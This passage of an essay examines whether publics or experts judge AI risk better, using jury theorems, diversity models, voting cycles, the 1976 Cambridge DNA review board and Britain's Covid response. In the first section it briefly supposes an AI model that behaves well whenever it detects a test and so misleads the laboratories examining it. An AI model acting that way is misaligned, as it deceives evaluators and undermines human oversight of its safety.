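Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have proved a version of Condorcet's jury theorem that allows for circumstances that affect all the voters. They assume that these circumstances are at least as likely to help voters by any given amount as to mislead them by that amount. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the circumstances favour the correct answer, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer.

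In such cases, adding sources helps more than adding voters. If the public could consult three independent tests, each misleading 30% of the time, and followed the result that at least two supported, the ceiling on its accuracy would rise from 70% to 78%. Specialists face the same ceiling if they all depend on one company's data. Even separate tests can share a flaw. For example, a model that behaved well whenever it detected a test would mislead every laboratory that examined it.

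Deliberation makes votes less independent because it gives everyone the same evidence, but it can also make each voter more accurate. If discussion raised individual accuracy from 40% to 80%, the majority vote of 101 people would go from almost always wrong to almost always right. Dietrich and Spiekermann conjecture that deliberation usually helps in this way, though they acknowledge that groups also spread misleading evidence and follow bad opinion leaders.

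### Competence without a track record

Whether somebody is competent depends on the type of question. A doctor's record with a familiar disease gives a fair idea of how she will do with the next patient. Nobody has a record of judging whether a superintelligent system is safe, so nobody knows whether voters would be right 55% or 45% of the time. The table shows that this difference determines whether a majority is likely to be right. Specialists' accuracy is also unknown, although they have at least judged weaker systems.

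The available evidence may also be too thin to settle the question, and then even a perfect reading of it can lead to the wrong answer. Voters might recognise that a system is dangerous but not that it will disable a power grid within two years, because evidence for such a specific claim rarely stands out beforehand. A public vote is therefore better suited to broad questions, such as whether current controls are adequate, than to detailed scenarios.

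Condorcet's jury theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before the vote. There may be no correct answer to how much risk is acceptable, and if so, the theorem gives no reason to expect a bigger group to do better.

### Rational voters who get it wrong

Voters can make the wrong collective choice even when nobody misleads them. In *Rational Incompetence of Voters*, Susumu Cato (2025) imagined voters who gather information, update their beliefs by Bayes's rule and want only to choose correctly. They differ from rationally ignorant voters, who don't bother to learn.

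Cato's numbers can describe an AI system that is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each voter independently notices a warning sign with a probability of 30% if the system is dangerous and 10% if it is safe. A voter who notices a sign puts the probability of danger at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, and votes to stop the release. A voter who notices nothing puts it at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9), or about 44%, and votes to go ahead. Both reason correctly, but 70% of voters will vote to release the system if it is dangerous, and 90% will if it is safe. A large electorate therefore almost always releases the system and is right about half the time, while a single voter would be right 60% of the time.

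Experts with the same information would vote the same way, so the result is as much a problem for epistocracy as for democracy. Cato describes a case in which experts are worse at stopping dangerous systems. If experts follow the evidence and the rest of the public votes at random, the public stops a dangerous system half the time and the experts almost never do. Over dangerous and safe systems together, however, each group is right half the time.

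With these numbers, about 30% of voters oppose releasing a dangerous system and only about 10% oppose releasing a safe one. A majority approves both, but a rule that required 80% approval would nearly always give the right result. Discussion before the vote could also work. A hundred people who compared notes would find about thirty warning signs if the system were dangerous and about ten if it were safe, so they could tell which kind they had. Both remedies require an estimate of how often dangerous systems give warning signs, and for a new kind of system that may be a guess.

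The result also depends on treating both mistakes as equally bad. If releasing a dangerous system were even 30% worse than stopping a safe one, a 44% chance of danger would lead every voter to vote to stop. The majority would still be right only half the time, but its mistakes would be the less harmful kind.

Cato gives another example, with three possible truths and only two signals, in which nobody ever votes for the middle option. If the right policy might be a ban, a licensing system or free development, and each voter hears either good news or bad news about AI, licensing could get no votes even when it was the right policy.

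### Diversity and ability

The voters in Condorcet's model never talk to one another. Lu Hong and Scott Page modelled something closer to deliberation in 2004 and summed up their result as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, people take turns improving a solution until nobody can improve it further. Everyone agrees which solutions are better, and nobody makes one worse. Each person sometimes gets stuck short of the best solution, but wherever one person gets stuck, somebody else can make progress.

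An example adapted from Álvaro Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, shows how two people with different skills can do better than many copies of the abler one. Suppose there are four safety plans for an AI system, A, B, C and D, with values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An engineer can turn A into B and C into D, but cannot improve B. An auditor can only turn B into C. Averaged over the four starting points, the engineer alone reaches 0.75 and the auditor 0.69, so the engineer is abler. Starting from A, however, the engineer gets stuck at B, and so would a hundred copies of the engineer. With the auditor's help, B becomes C, which the engineer can then turn into D.

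Hong and Page proved that under such conditions a large enough random group will do better than an equally large group of the best individual performers. Hélène Landemore based part of her case for democracy on this result. She argues that since nobody can foresee which perspectives future political problems will require, the easiest way to have enough of them is to include everyone. The argument suits AI well because AI's effects may first appear in a hospital or classroom that no selection committee thought of. Landemore and Sakai acknowledge in *Revisiting Plato's Cave* that the theorem is more controversial than Condorcet's.

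Much of the controversy began with the mathematician Abigail Thompson's October 2014 article, *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* She found that the theorem was false as stated. If two solutions are equally good, the group can get stuck switching between them. Ruling out ties fixes this, but Thompson thought the repaired theorem was trivial. It assumes that the whole group together always succeeds and that its best member sometimes fails, which already implies that the group does better.

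The "best" group in the theorem also consists of copies of a single problem-solver. Thompson illustrates this with six problem-solvers, one for each face of a die. A random group, chosen by fifty rolls, will almost certainly include all six. In 10,000 rolls, the best problem-solver will come up far more than fifty times, so the best fifty are all copies of the same one and together do no better than one alone. The theorem therefore compares everybody, including the best, with the best alone. An employer choosing among applicants, or a government choosing between a citizens' assembly and a panel of specialists, faces a different choice because real specialists are not copies of one another.

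Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* that Thompson's criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that she did not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. But validity was not her main complaint, and a valid theorem can still offer little support for the political conclusions people draw from it.

Romaniega pressed this point against Landemore. He showed that the theorem's assumptions imply that a large enough random group always finds the best answer and agrees on it unanimously, which Landemore herself does not expect of real deliberation. He also proved a rival theorem in which members can block one another's proposals, and a less varied group of reliably able people outperforms a fully varied group whose members are very slightly less able. He attaches no social importance to this theorem and uses it to show how much the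 conclusion depends on the assumptions. Landemore has argued that an uninformed participant can at most delay a deliberation, since the others will weed out bad input. That is true if nobody can make a solution worse, but a persuasive lobbyist could do so by talking an assembly out of a sound safety rule.

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, which is better evidence than the theorem. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated it. In its version, problem-solvers searched for the highest point on a loop of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100. Each problem-solver followed its own rule of three step lengths, and the members of a group took turns. Groups of nine randomly chosen problem-solvers reached an average height of 94.82, while groups of the nine best individuals reached 92.53. The random group won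 in 97.6% of 1,000 runs, although its margin was small.

Thompson attributed such results to randomness, because groups she built to be as diverse as possible did worse than the typical random group. Daniel Singer defended the original interpretation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), arguing that the dispute shows a need for clearer measures of diversity. Grim and colleagues agree with him that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones.

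Grim and colleagues raise an objection that is more important for AI. On a completely random landscape, the rules that work best on one problem are no use on the next, so the "best" individuals are just lucky. Real experts can usually apply their skill to similar problems. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points similar in height, so that skill carried over from one landscape to another, groups of experts typically beat more diverse groups.

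An engineer who has found flaws in twenty AI models will probably be good at finding them in the next one. But nobody has experience predicting how a society would change after superintelligence, so the case for including everyone is stronger for AI's social effects than for its technical safety. The case is weakest where people disagree about which outcomes are better, because Hong and Page assume that everyone agrees on this.

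Landemore also relies on a formula for group predictions. The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses, which measures their diversity. Suppose an AI system will learn a skill in 30 months, and two people guess 20 and 40. Their average squared error and their diversity are both 100, so the group's error is zero. Landemore concludes that extra diversity reduces the group's error as much as extra ability does. Romaniega objects that one cannot raise diversity while holding individual error fixed. If a third person guesses 120 months, diversity rises from 100 to 1,867, but the group's average moves to 60 months and its squared error rises from 0 to 900.

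### Consistent voters and an inconsistent majority

Consistent voters can form an inconsistent majority, as the earlier example of three camps voting on a release showed. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it can also arise over a pause in AI development. Suppose three voters agree that a pause is justified if, and only if, AI could escape control and a pause would reduce that risk. Ana accepts both premises, Ben only the first and Chloe only the second. Each premise wins by two votes to one, but only Ana supports the pause.

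The group can vote on the pause itself and reject it, or vote on the two premises and accept what follows from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the better method depends roughly on whether people judge the premises or the conclusion more reliably.

Voting on the premises can give a very different result from voting directly on the pause. Suppose both premises are true, and each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of being right about each premise, independently. A voter supports the pause only if she is right about both, which happens 36% of the time, so a direct vote approves the pause less than 1% of the time. A vote on the premises approves it about 96% of the time. But voting on the premises can also impose a pause that most voters oppose, and it gives power to whoever writes the list of premises. For example, adding "China would pause too" might change the result.

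### Voting cycles

With three or more options, majorities may not even have a favourite. Suppose a country is choosing between a ban on superintelligence, a licensing system and free development, and its voters form three equal camps:

- Camp 1 prefers a ban to licensing, and licensing to free development.
- Camp 2 prefers licensing to free development, and free development to a ban.
- Camp 3 prefers free development to a ban, and a ban to licensing, perhaps because it thinks licences would hand the technology to a few large companies.

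Suppose a country is split into three camps, any two of which form a majority. Two camps prefer a ban to licensing, two prefer licensing to free development, and two prefer free development to a ban. Whatever the country chooses, a majority would rather have something else. If it votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that problems of this kind extend well beyond majority rule, and the political scientist William Riker later argued that they make the idea of a popular will meaningless.

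A cycle cannot occur if all the voters' preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that the options can be arranged in one line so that every voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. Here the line would run from a ban through licensing to free development. Camps 1 and 2 fit this line, but Camp 3 prefers both ends to the middle. If Camp 3 came to prefer licensing to a ban, licensing would beat both alternatives. It would also be the median voter's favourite, which makes it a natural compromise.

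John Dryzek and Christian List suggested in 2003 that deliberation can bring this about without making people agree on what to do. Participants first agree on the main issue, such as how strictly to control AI, and place the options in the same order on that scale. Each person then picks a favourite and ranks the other options by their distance from it. List calls the result "meta-agreement" because people agree about what they disagree about.

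List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested the idea on nine deliberative polls covering thirteen issues, from electricity supply in Texas to the British monarchy. For each issue they measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single ordering of the options along a line. After deliberation this share was 10 percentage points higher on average. On sharing tax revenue among the towns around New Haven, it rose from 52% to 80%. The average rise was 15 points among participants who knew the most at the end and 5 among the others, so the most knowledgeable were probably not just copying politicians. Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the thirteen issues.

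These results offer only limited encouragement for AI, which is now a prominent issue, because the gains came entirely from the ten less prominent issues. On the three most prominent ones, the share fell slightly, and among the less knowledgeable participants it fell by 11 points. List and colleagues found that deliberation can make cycles less likely, but they had no case in which it removed one, because on all thirteen issues there was an option that no other could beat, both before and after the discussions.

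AI policy options may also not fit on a single line. A voter who mainly fears an accident will rank them by how strictly they control the technology, while one who mainly fears a monopoly will rank them by how widely they spread it. Camp 3's preferences make sense for someone who fears a monopoly, and learning more about AI might only strengthen them.

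## Cambridge, 1976: a lay panel rules on genetic engineering

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked nine residents to judge whether the universities could safely do recombinant DNA research. Scientists disagreed about the danger, which nobody had observed. Nobody had a track record on the question, just as nobody has one on superintelligence.

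In recombinant DNA research, scientists cut a gene out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, often a bacterium, which copies the gene as it multiplies. Much of the work used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that an altered strain would escape and spread cancer or antibiotic resistance.

### What the scientists had already decided

Scientists raised the alarm themselves in July 1974, when a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues to put off two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes one as giving bacteria a type of resistance they did not already have, and the other as joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another.

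The pause ended in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, a history published in 2025, the 155 participants were mostly molecular biologists but included 16 journalists, three lawyers and one medical ethicist. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes the outcome as an agreement among the scientists to resume their experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that drew largely on the conference. They graded laboratories from P1 to P4 by the strength of their physical barriers, and host bacteria by how unlikely they were to survive outside the laboratory.

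Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can restrain themselves for a time, but the technicians and neighbours who would have been exposed to an accident had no part in it. *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* (Botelho, 2019) notes that scholars of science have long criticised the conference as insular. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, made the same complaint at the time in an open letter to the participants.

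### How the city became involved

Harvard planned to turn two rooms into a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest grade of containment. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) found that the university announced a public meeting about the building work in a local newspaper's classified advertisements. The notice mentioned tumours and viruses but not recombinant DNA. Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned of the plan in June 1976 from a cover story in the *Boston Phoenix*. He enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem.

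Vellucci opened hearings on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople. The experts disagreed in public. Biologist Mark Ptashne supported the laboratory, while his Harvard colleagues Ruth Hubbard and George Wald, a Nobel laureate, opposed it.

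On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. Scheffler writes that it covered all recombinant DNA work in the city, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written that year, limits it to experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories. The narrower version fits better with the city's instructions to its review board, which concerned P3 research. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the moratorium was later extended by three months.

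### Nine residents and a narrow question

The council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Writing for the City of Cambridge (1976), he said he had approached residents "from different walks of life" and explained why he had rejected two obvious alternatives. On a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, he expected the two sides to compete for the neutral members' votes. He rejected a board of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, and most of them already had a settled view.

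The chairman was the city's health commissioner. The others were a businessman who had been mayor, a former city councillor, a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, a science policy scholar at Tufts University whom Scheffler describes as aligned with Science for the People. An official picked all nine, so the board was not a minipublic like modern citizens' assemblies. Its members also had better connections and more medical knowledge than a random sample would have had. But none of them did the research in question or depended on it for a living.

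The panel had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. Its members could ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the universities' own safety committees, and could hire consultants if Sullivan approved. They wrote in their report that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were beyond their scope, so they never had to settle whether people should alter genes at all, a question on which more testimony might not have helped.

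The Crimson reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours. Few voters will ever spend that much time on a public question. The members cross-examined experts from both sides over about five months, a procedure Cambridge Day compares to a jury's. They also visited the laboratories. The biologist Phillip Sharp, who hosted them at MIT, recalls in *From Controversy to Cure*, "I think we built a relationship."

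According to Scheffler, the research had to be proved safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". Taken literally, that standard would have stopped the research, since nobody could prove that an unobserved danger did not exist. The panel members came closer to judging the risk acceptable if the laboratories took more precautions.

### The verdict and the law

The board unanimously recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The council received the report in January 1977 and passed an ordinance on 7 February by nine votes to none, with even Vellucci voting in favor.

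Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, although the NIH could enforce them only on researchers it funded. Every P3 experiment had to use bacteria certified as EK2, meaning very unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Laboratories had to train their staff, test the altered bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect any living in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses. Each university's safety committee had to include a community member with no ties to the university. The city banned any experiment requiring stricter containment than P3 with EK2. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review proposals and inspect laboratories, and the city could fine violators $200 a day or close their premises.

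The board could only advise, which puts it at level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, but the council enacted almost everything the board proposed.

### Whether the board was right

Later evidence supports the residents' decision to allow the research, though their extra precautions were probably unnecessary. The US National Academies record that the NIH's outright ban on some experiments ended in 1978, and that nearly 90% of recombinant DNA experiments eventually became exempt from the guidelines. Harvard never used its new laboratory for P3 work, because the NIH had relaxed its rules by the time the building was ready.

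But the NIH had reached much the same answer seven months earlier. A city that trusted the NIH would have been just as right about the danger, and sooner. One correct verdict is also weak evidence of how reliable such a board would be on other questions.

There is better evidence that the board's members understood what they were deciding. Their additions dealt with plausible ways for a dangerous strain to escape, such as through a worker's gut. Wald opposed the research and Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department, supported it, but both praised the board to The Harvard Crimson. Wald said it had done a "highly successful job educating itself" and had shown sober judgment. When the federal government later added non-scientists to the NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA, Berg and others protested because, according to the National Library of Medicine, they feared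 laypeople would not understand the science. The Cambridge board is a good counterexample, though its members had far more time to learn than most committees do.

Some of the board's reputation comes from people who already favoured public participation. Krimsky wrote one of the standard histories of the dispute, and reviewers accused him of bias because he had served on the board. The main histories also draw heavily on an archive at MIT whose founder, Charles Weiner, had wondered how scientists could exclude the public from a matter of public concern. Praise from Wald and Meselson is more convincing because they disagreed about the research.

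None of the accounts establishes why the board worked. The members credited their independence, writing that worry about universities losing money or researchers "was never an issue in the deliberations". They also had existing guidelines to amend, which is much easier than writing safety rules from scratch.

### What it cost and what it brought

The delay hurt some researchers. Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard professor, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of the controversy, as Gizmodo recounts. After the ordinance passed, the MIT virologist David Baltimore complained to the provost that it forbade work the NIH allowed, writing, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their laboratory was finished, and the chemist Walter Gilbert did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory.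 Cambridge's health commissioner admitted that many biologists felt severely handicapped, but he was unmoved and suggested that the rule was a reason to create suitably safe bacteria if none existed.

The ordinance's longer-term effect surprised people on both sides. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that the strict rules created a business-friendly environment that anchored the biotechnology industry in the city. Scheffler's archival work shows how this happened. When the Swiss company Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge to neighbouring cities partly because Cambridge had already been through its public dispute. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to question its plans, the city considered a ban, and the company gave up the site. After meeting more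 opposition in Boston, it settled in Cambridge in 1982.

The ordinance only partly explains the growth of biotechnology in Cambridge. Biogen's scientific advisers insisted on being near MIT or Harvard, and companies around San Francisco did well while avoiding towns with strict rules. The Cambridge rules were also more fragile than their reputation suggests. By 1979, the oversight committee had lost too many members to function. The city had also accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978, and discovered this only when Biogen asked about the rules. In 1981, the council passed a revised version that added a separate process for large-scale work and made companies pay to comply with its safety rules.

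The Cambridge Public Health Department still thinks the arrangement worked. Its *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) contrasts the fear in outlying towns with recent disputes about laboratories in Cambridge, which have concerned nuisance and housing. The department has an interest in saying so, but the contrast fits the history of Somerville and Boston.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

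Fifty years later, some people see Cambridge as a model for AI. Michael John Gorman, who directs the MIT Museum, wrote in an essay quoted by MIT News that the city had found "a third path" between reckless acceleration and fearful prohibition. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* also uses the history of biotechnology to argue that it is never enough for experts to police themselves. The Cambridge case supports the claim that laypeople can judge a disputed technical risk if they have months to study it. But Cambridge had several advantages that a public deciding about transformative AI would lack.

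Enforcement was easy because the experiments took place in a few known buildings that the city could inspect or close. But the city had no power over research elsewhere, and Gilbert and Maniatis continued their work outside Cambridge. This did little harm only because the bacteria turned out to be safe. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, had told the *Boston Phoenix* that "if an organism escapes we might as well be talking about the world". If the worst fears had been correct, bacteria that escaped from a laboratory in New York could have reached Cambridge. The Cambridge board did nothing to solve this problem, which a city or country that banned superintelligence would also face.

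The research could also wait. Seven months passed between the first moratorium vote and the ordinance, less time than California took to pass SB 53. At the rates METR measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would at least double in seven months, and might more than triple. Leading AI developers could conceivably pause for that long if all of them did, but a company that stopped alone would fall behind, as some Cambridge biologists feared they would.

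The experiments usually involved less than ten litres of bacteria, and a laboratory could destroy its cultures. The NIH could therefore relax its rules as experience accumulated, and the board's first answer did not have to be final. But a mistake could be undone only while the bacteria stayed inside the laboratory. Hubbard warned the council that it was playing a game "whose rules we will not know until it is too late". Developers can likewise test a weak AI model and withdraw it, but they cannot recall one that has escaped their control or that thousands of people have copied. It is also unclear how much tests on weak models reveal about much stronger ones.

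The largest difference is money, since most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions, whereas most AI scientists work for companies, as Berg later noted according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*. Commercial interests later influenced Cambridge's own oversight. In 1980 Sullivan told the revived oversight committee that its task was "not to obstruct" the industry. The city still made Biogen sterilise its waste and share the cost of enforcement, but it dropped the idea of annual permit reviews, which the company had opposed. No residents came to object when Biogen applied to expand in 1982. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled that Vellucci, before a hearing that year, promised to "roast" him in public but added, "don't worry I want you here." The city needed the jobs and the tax revenue. A public body ruling on transformative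 AI today would face that pressure from the start.

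## Covid-19: institutions facing a fast-growing threat

Cambridge took seven months to rule on a danger that turned out to be small, whereas governments in early 2020 had a few weeks to respond to Covid-19, which was a real and fast-growing threat. Many responded late. People who worry about AI often cite the pandemic as evidence of how governments will handle AI. Whether the pandemic also counts against public deliberation depends on who made the mistakes.

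### Why people compare Covid with AI

*What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026), an account of an AI conference in Berkeley that autumn, quotes an AI company employee as saying that "we are standing roughly in December 2019". Others at the conference made the same comparison.

The comparison between Covid-19 and AI rests partly on exponential growth. On 23 March 2020 the British government's scientific advisers estimated that cases were doubling every three to four days. If infections double every three and a half days, 1,000 become 4,000 in a week and 256,000 in four weeks. By METR's measure, the length of tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months. A week's delay in March 2020 therefore allowed as many doublings as an eight-month delay would in AI. AI's growth is much slower, but many laws take longer than eight months to pass.

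Both threats also involve early warnings, disagreement among experts and costly precautions. Western countries had at least a month's notice while the virus spread in China, but scientists did not yet agree on whether people without symptoms could pass it on. Precautions look wasteful until the threat arrives, and then they look cheap. Hallett (2025) notes in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, part of the UK pandemic inquiry's report, that Public Health England had a budget of £287 million in the year before the pandemic. The government later allocated £37 billion, about 130 times as much, to testing and contact tracing.

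### The pessimists and their critics

AI-safety researchers were drawing lessons from Covid within months of the first lockdowns. Some had hoped for a "slow takeoff", in which AI would advance gradually. On one definition, the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. A slow takeoff would give governments time to learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree that there was a problem.

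Covid gave governments the same opportunities, and most wasted them. They had dealt with SARS but did not adjust their plans for a virus that spread through people who felt well. Most did not use the month's notice to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. In March 2020 many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu, so a government that waited for general agreement was bound to act late.

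Some people who think AI will probably destroy humanity point out that the US government blocked private Covid tests, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought and told citizens not to use such equipment. They conclude that a small AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not make governments act sensibly. They think humanity will survive only if safety research, company management and public policy all go well, and that a world that handled a familiar kind of threat so badly will probably fail at several of these.

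Other researchers doubt that Covid-19 is a good comparison for AI. Most governments took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast if the dangers of AI were apparent several years ahead. Researchers may also be able to find the causes of dangerous behaviour in weak AI systems and fix them before anyone builds strong ones. And governments seem to have reacted faster to the Omicron variant in late 2021 than to the original virus, which suggests that they improve with practice. Pessimists can answer that the worst failures of 2020 were failures to apply simple arithmetic about doubling, which required no new science. Practice also won't help much if the first serious AI accident is so destructive that nobody gets to use its lessons.

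Members of LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate takes place, have sometimes congratulated themselves on recognising the threat of Covid early, but *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?* calls this a myth. Shops in several North American cities sold out of face masks in January 2020, well before the oldest post with the forum's Covid tag. If that is right, many ordinary shoppers recognised the threat at least as early as the forum's members did.

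### The first British lockdown

The UK offers unusually detailed evidence because Baroness Hallett's inquiry compared how the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland handled the same emergency. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett summed up their response as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month".

Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair the government's crisis committee until 2 March. The next day the government published a plan that aimed to slow the virus rather than stop it. On 13 March the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) concluded that there were several times as many cases as it had thought, and that hospitals would be overwhelmed. On 16 March the government asked people to keep their distance and isolate. It closed schools and pubs from 20 March, and on 23 March it ordered everyone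 to stay at home.

Hallett thinks the governments should have ordered the lockdown a week earlier. She rejects the view that they were wrong to impose one at all, because by then they had no acceptable alternative. But the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if they had introduced milder restrictions before 16 March.

Criticism of the decisions made in March 2020 relies partly on hindsight, since officials lacked tests and good data. The autumn decisions are harder to excuse, because by then scientists understood the virus much better and had predicted a second wave. Yet ministers in England rejected a short lockdown in late September or early October and had to impose a longer one on 5 November.

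### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

According to the executive summary of the inquiry's report, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), modelling "has established" that a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The percentage comes from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, and the inquiry calculated the number of deaths itself.

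The UK's statistics regulator objected that this passage overstated how certain the result was (Humpherson 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK*). Humpherson had also learned from Ferguson that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The figure is therefore for a scenario in which voluntary distancing began on 9 March and lockdown on 16 March.

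Deaths had peaked by 10 April, 18 days after the lockdown began on 23 March. People who died of Covid typically did so about three weeks after catching it, so infections may already have been falling when the lockdown began. If they were, the voluntary measures had done much to slow the spread, and earlier advice alone might have saved many of the lives that an earlier lockdown would have saved.

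Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, longstanding critics of the case for lockdowns, accused the inquiry of presenting speculation as historical fact. The inquiry's secretary, Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but stood by the finding on timing, which rests on all the evidence and not on one model. The estimate of 23,000 lives also covers only the period up to 1 July 2020. Nick Triggle pointed out in the BBC's live coverage that the report does not suggest an earlier lockdown would have lowered the toll of the whole pandemic, which reached 227,000 deaths in the UK. The evidence that Britain acted too late is much better than the evidence about how many deaths the delay caused.

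### Who made the mistakes

Britain locked down late partly because its experts underestimated the public. According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, and the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, recommended until 14 and 15 March that restrictions be held back until infections were closer to their peak, because they feared the public would tire of the rules. Hallett found that this idea of "behavioural fatigue" had no basis in behavioural science. SAGE had a subgroup of behavioural scientists, but the government under-used it, and one of the leading modellers described its links with his own group as "non-existent initially". Most people complied with the lockdown when it came.

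Scientific caution also took time. An Imperial College modeller told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that his group had published an estimate of the virus's fatality rate on 11 February. The government's modelling committee wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups, and did not report a figure until after 1 March. Independent estimates make a group's judgment more reliable, as Condorcet's theorem implies, but at the growth rate of mid-March the epidemic would have doubled about five times in those 19 days.

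*The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy*, a study of SAGE's papers and evidence to Parliament, finds that policy before the lockdown closely matched SAGE's advice, although critics have often blamed ministers for ignoring scientists. The Institute for Government's *Science advice in a crisis* (2020) criticises ministers for relying on SAGE to make up for the lack of a government strategy, and for at times waiting to act until the evidence was overwhelming. The inquiry likewise found that the government never gave SAGE clear objectives. How much schooling children should lose to protect older people is a question of values that epidemiologists could not answer for the country, and ministers who said they were "following the science" avoided answering it.

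Other failures predated the pandemic. The government had planned for influenza, the country could not test enough people to see where the virus was, and the health department had assured ministers that everything was ready.

The public had almost no part in these decisions. Ministers used public health laws that reduced Parliament's scrutiny, and often bypassed even the Cabinet. Nobody convened a citizens' assembly before the first lockdown, and there would barely have been time for one. The case therefore provides little evidence of how well citizens would have deliberated. But it weakens the assumption that a small group of officials and specialists will act quickly if freed from public debate.

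The four governments organised their decision-making differently, which allows a rough comparison. The table draws on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* and Hallett's statement.

| Government | Who took the decisions | Autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| UK, for England | Johnson and his advisers, often without the Cabinet | Weak restrictions, then a national lockdown on 5 November |
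| Wales | The whole Cabinet, mostly by consensus | A two-week lockdown 18 days after advice to tighten the rules, and the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations from August to December |
| Scotland | The first minister and a few colleagues | Fast, strict local measures and no nationwide lockdown that autumn |
| Northern Ireland | A power-sharing executive divided by party disputes | Four weeks of restrictions when advisers had recommended six |

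Wales had the most inclusive Cabinet but did poorly in the autumn, while Scotland concentrated power and did better. But England also left decisions to a small circle, with bad results. Because the four cases differed in many other ways, they cannot show which arrangement is best, but they suggest that prompt action mattered more than how many ministers took part in decisions.

### Democracies and autocracies

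Reported deaths are an unreliable basis for comparing countries. *Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19*, an October 2025 post by the blogger niplav, puts the worldwide toll at 6 million or more deaths, but at more than 25 million when measured by excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected. The lower count therefore misses most of the deaths, and it misses more where governments test little or hide bad news. Early studies using reported deaths tended to find that democracies had done worse, while several later studies using excess deaths found that democracies had done better or that there was little difference.

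China's response to Covid-19 shows that an autocracy can contain a virus but also hide information about it. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning his colleagues about the disease. The state then kept infections low for most of three years, before it abruptly dropped its controls in December 2022 and published death figures that few outside experts believed. New Zealand, a democracy, also kept the virus out for most of 2020 and 2021 without needing to silence doctors, though being an island helped.

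### Expert bodies at their slowest and fastest

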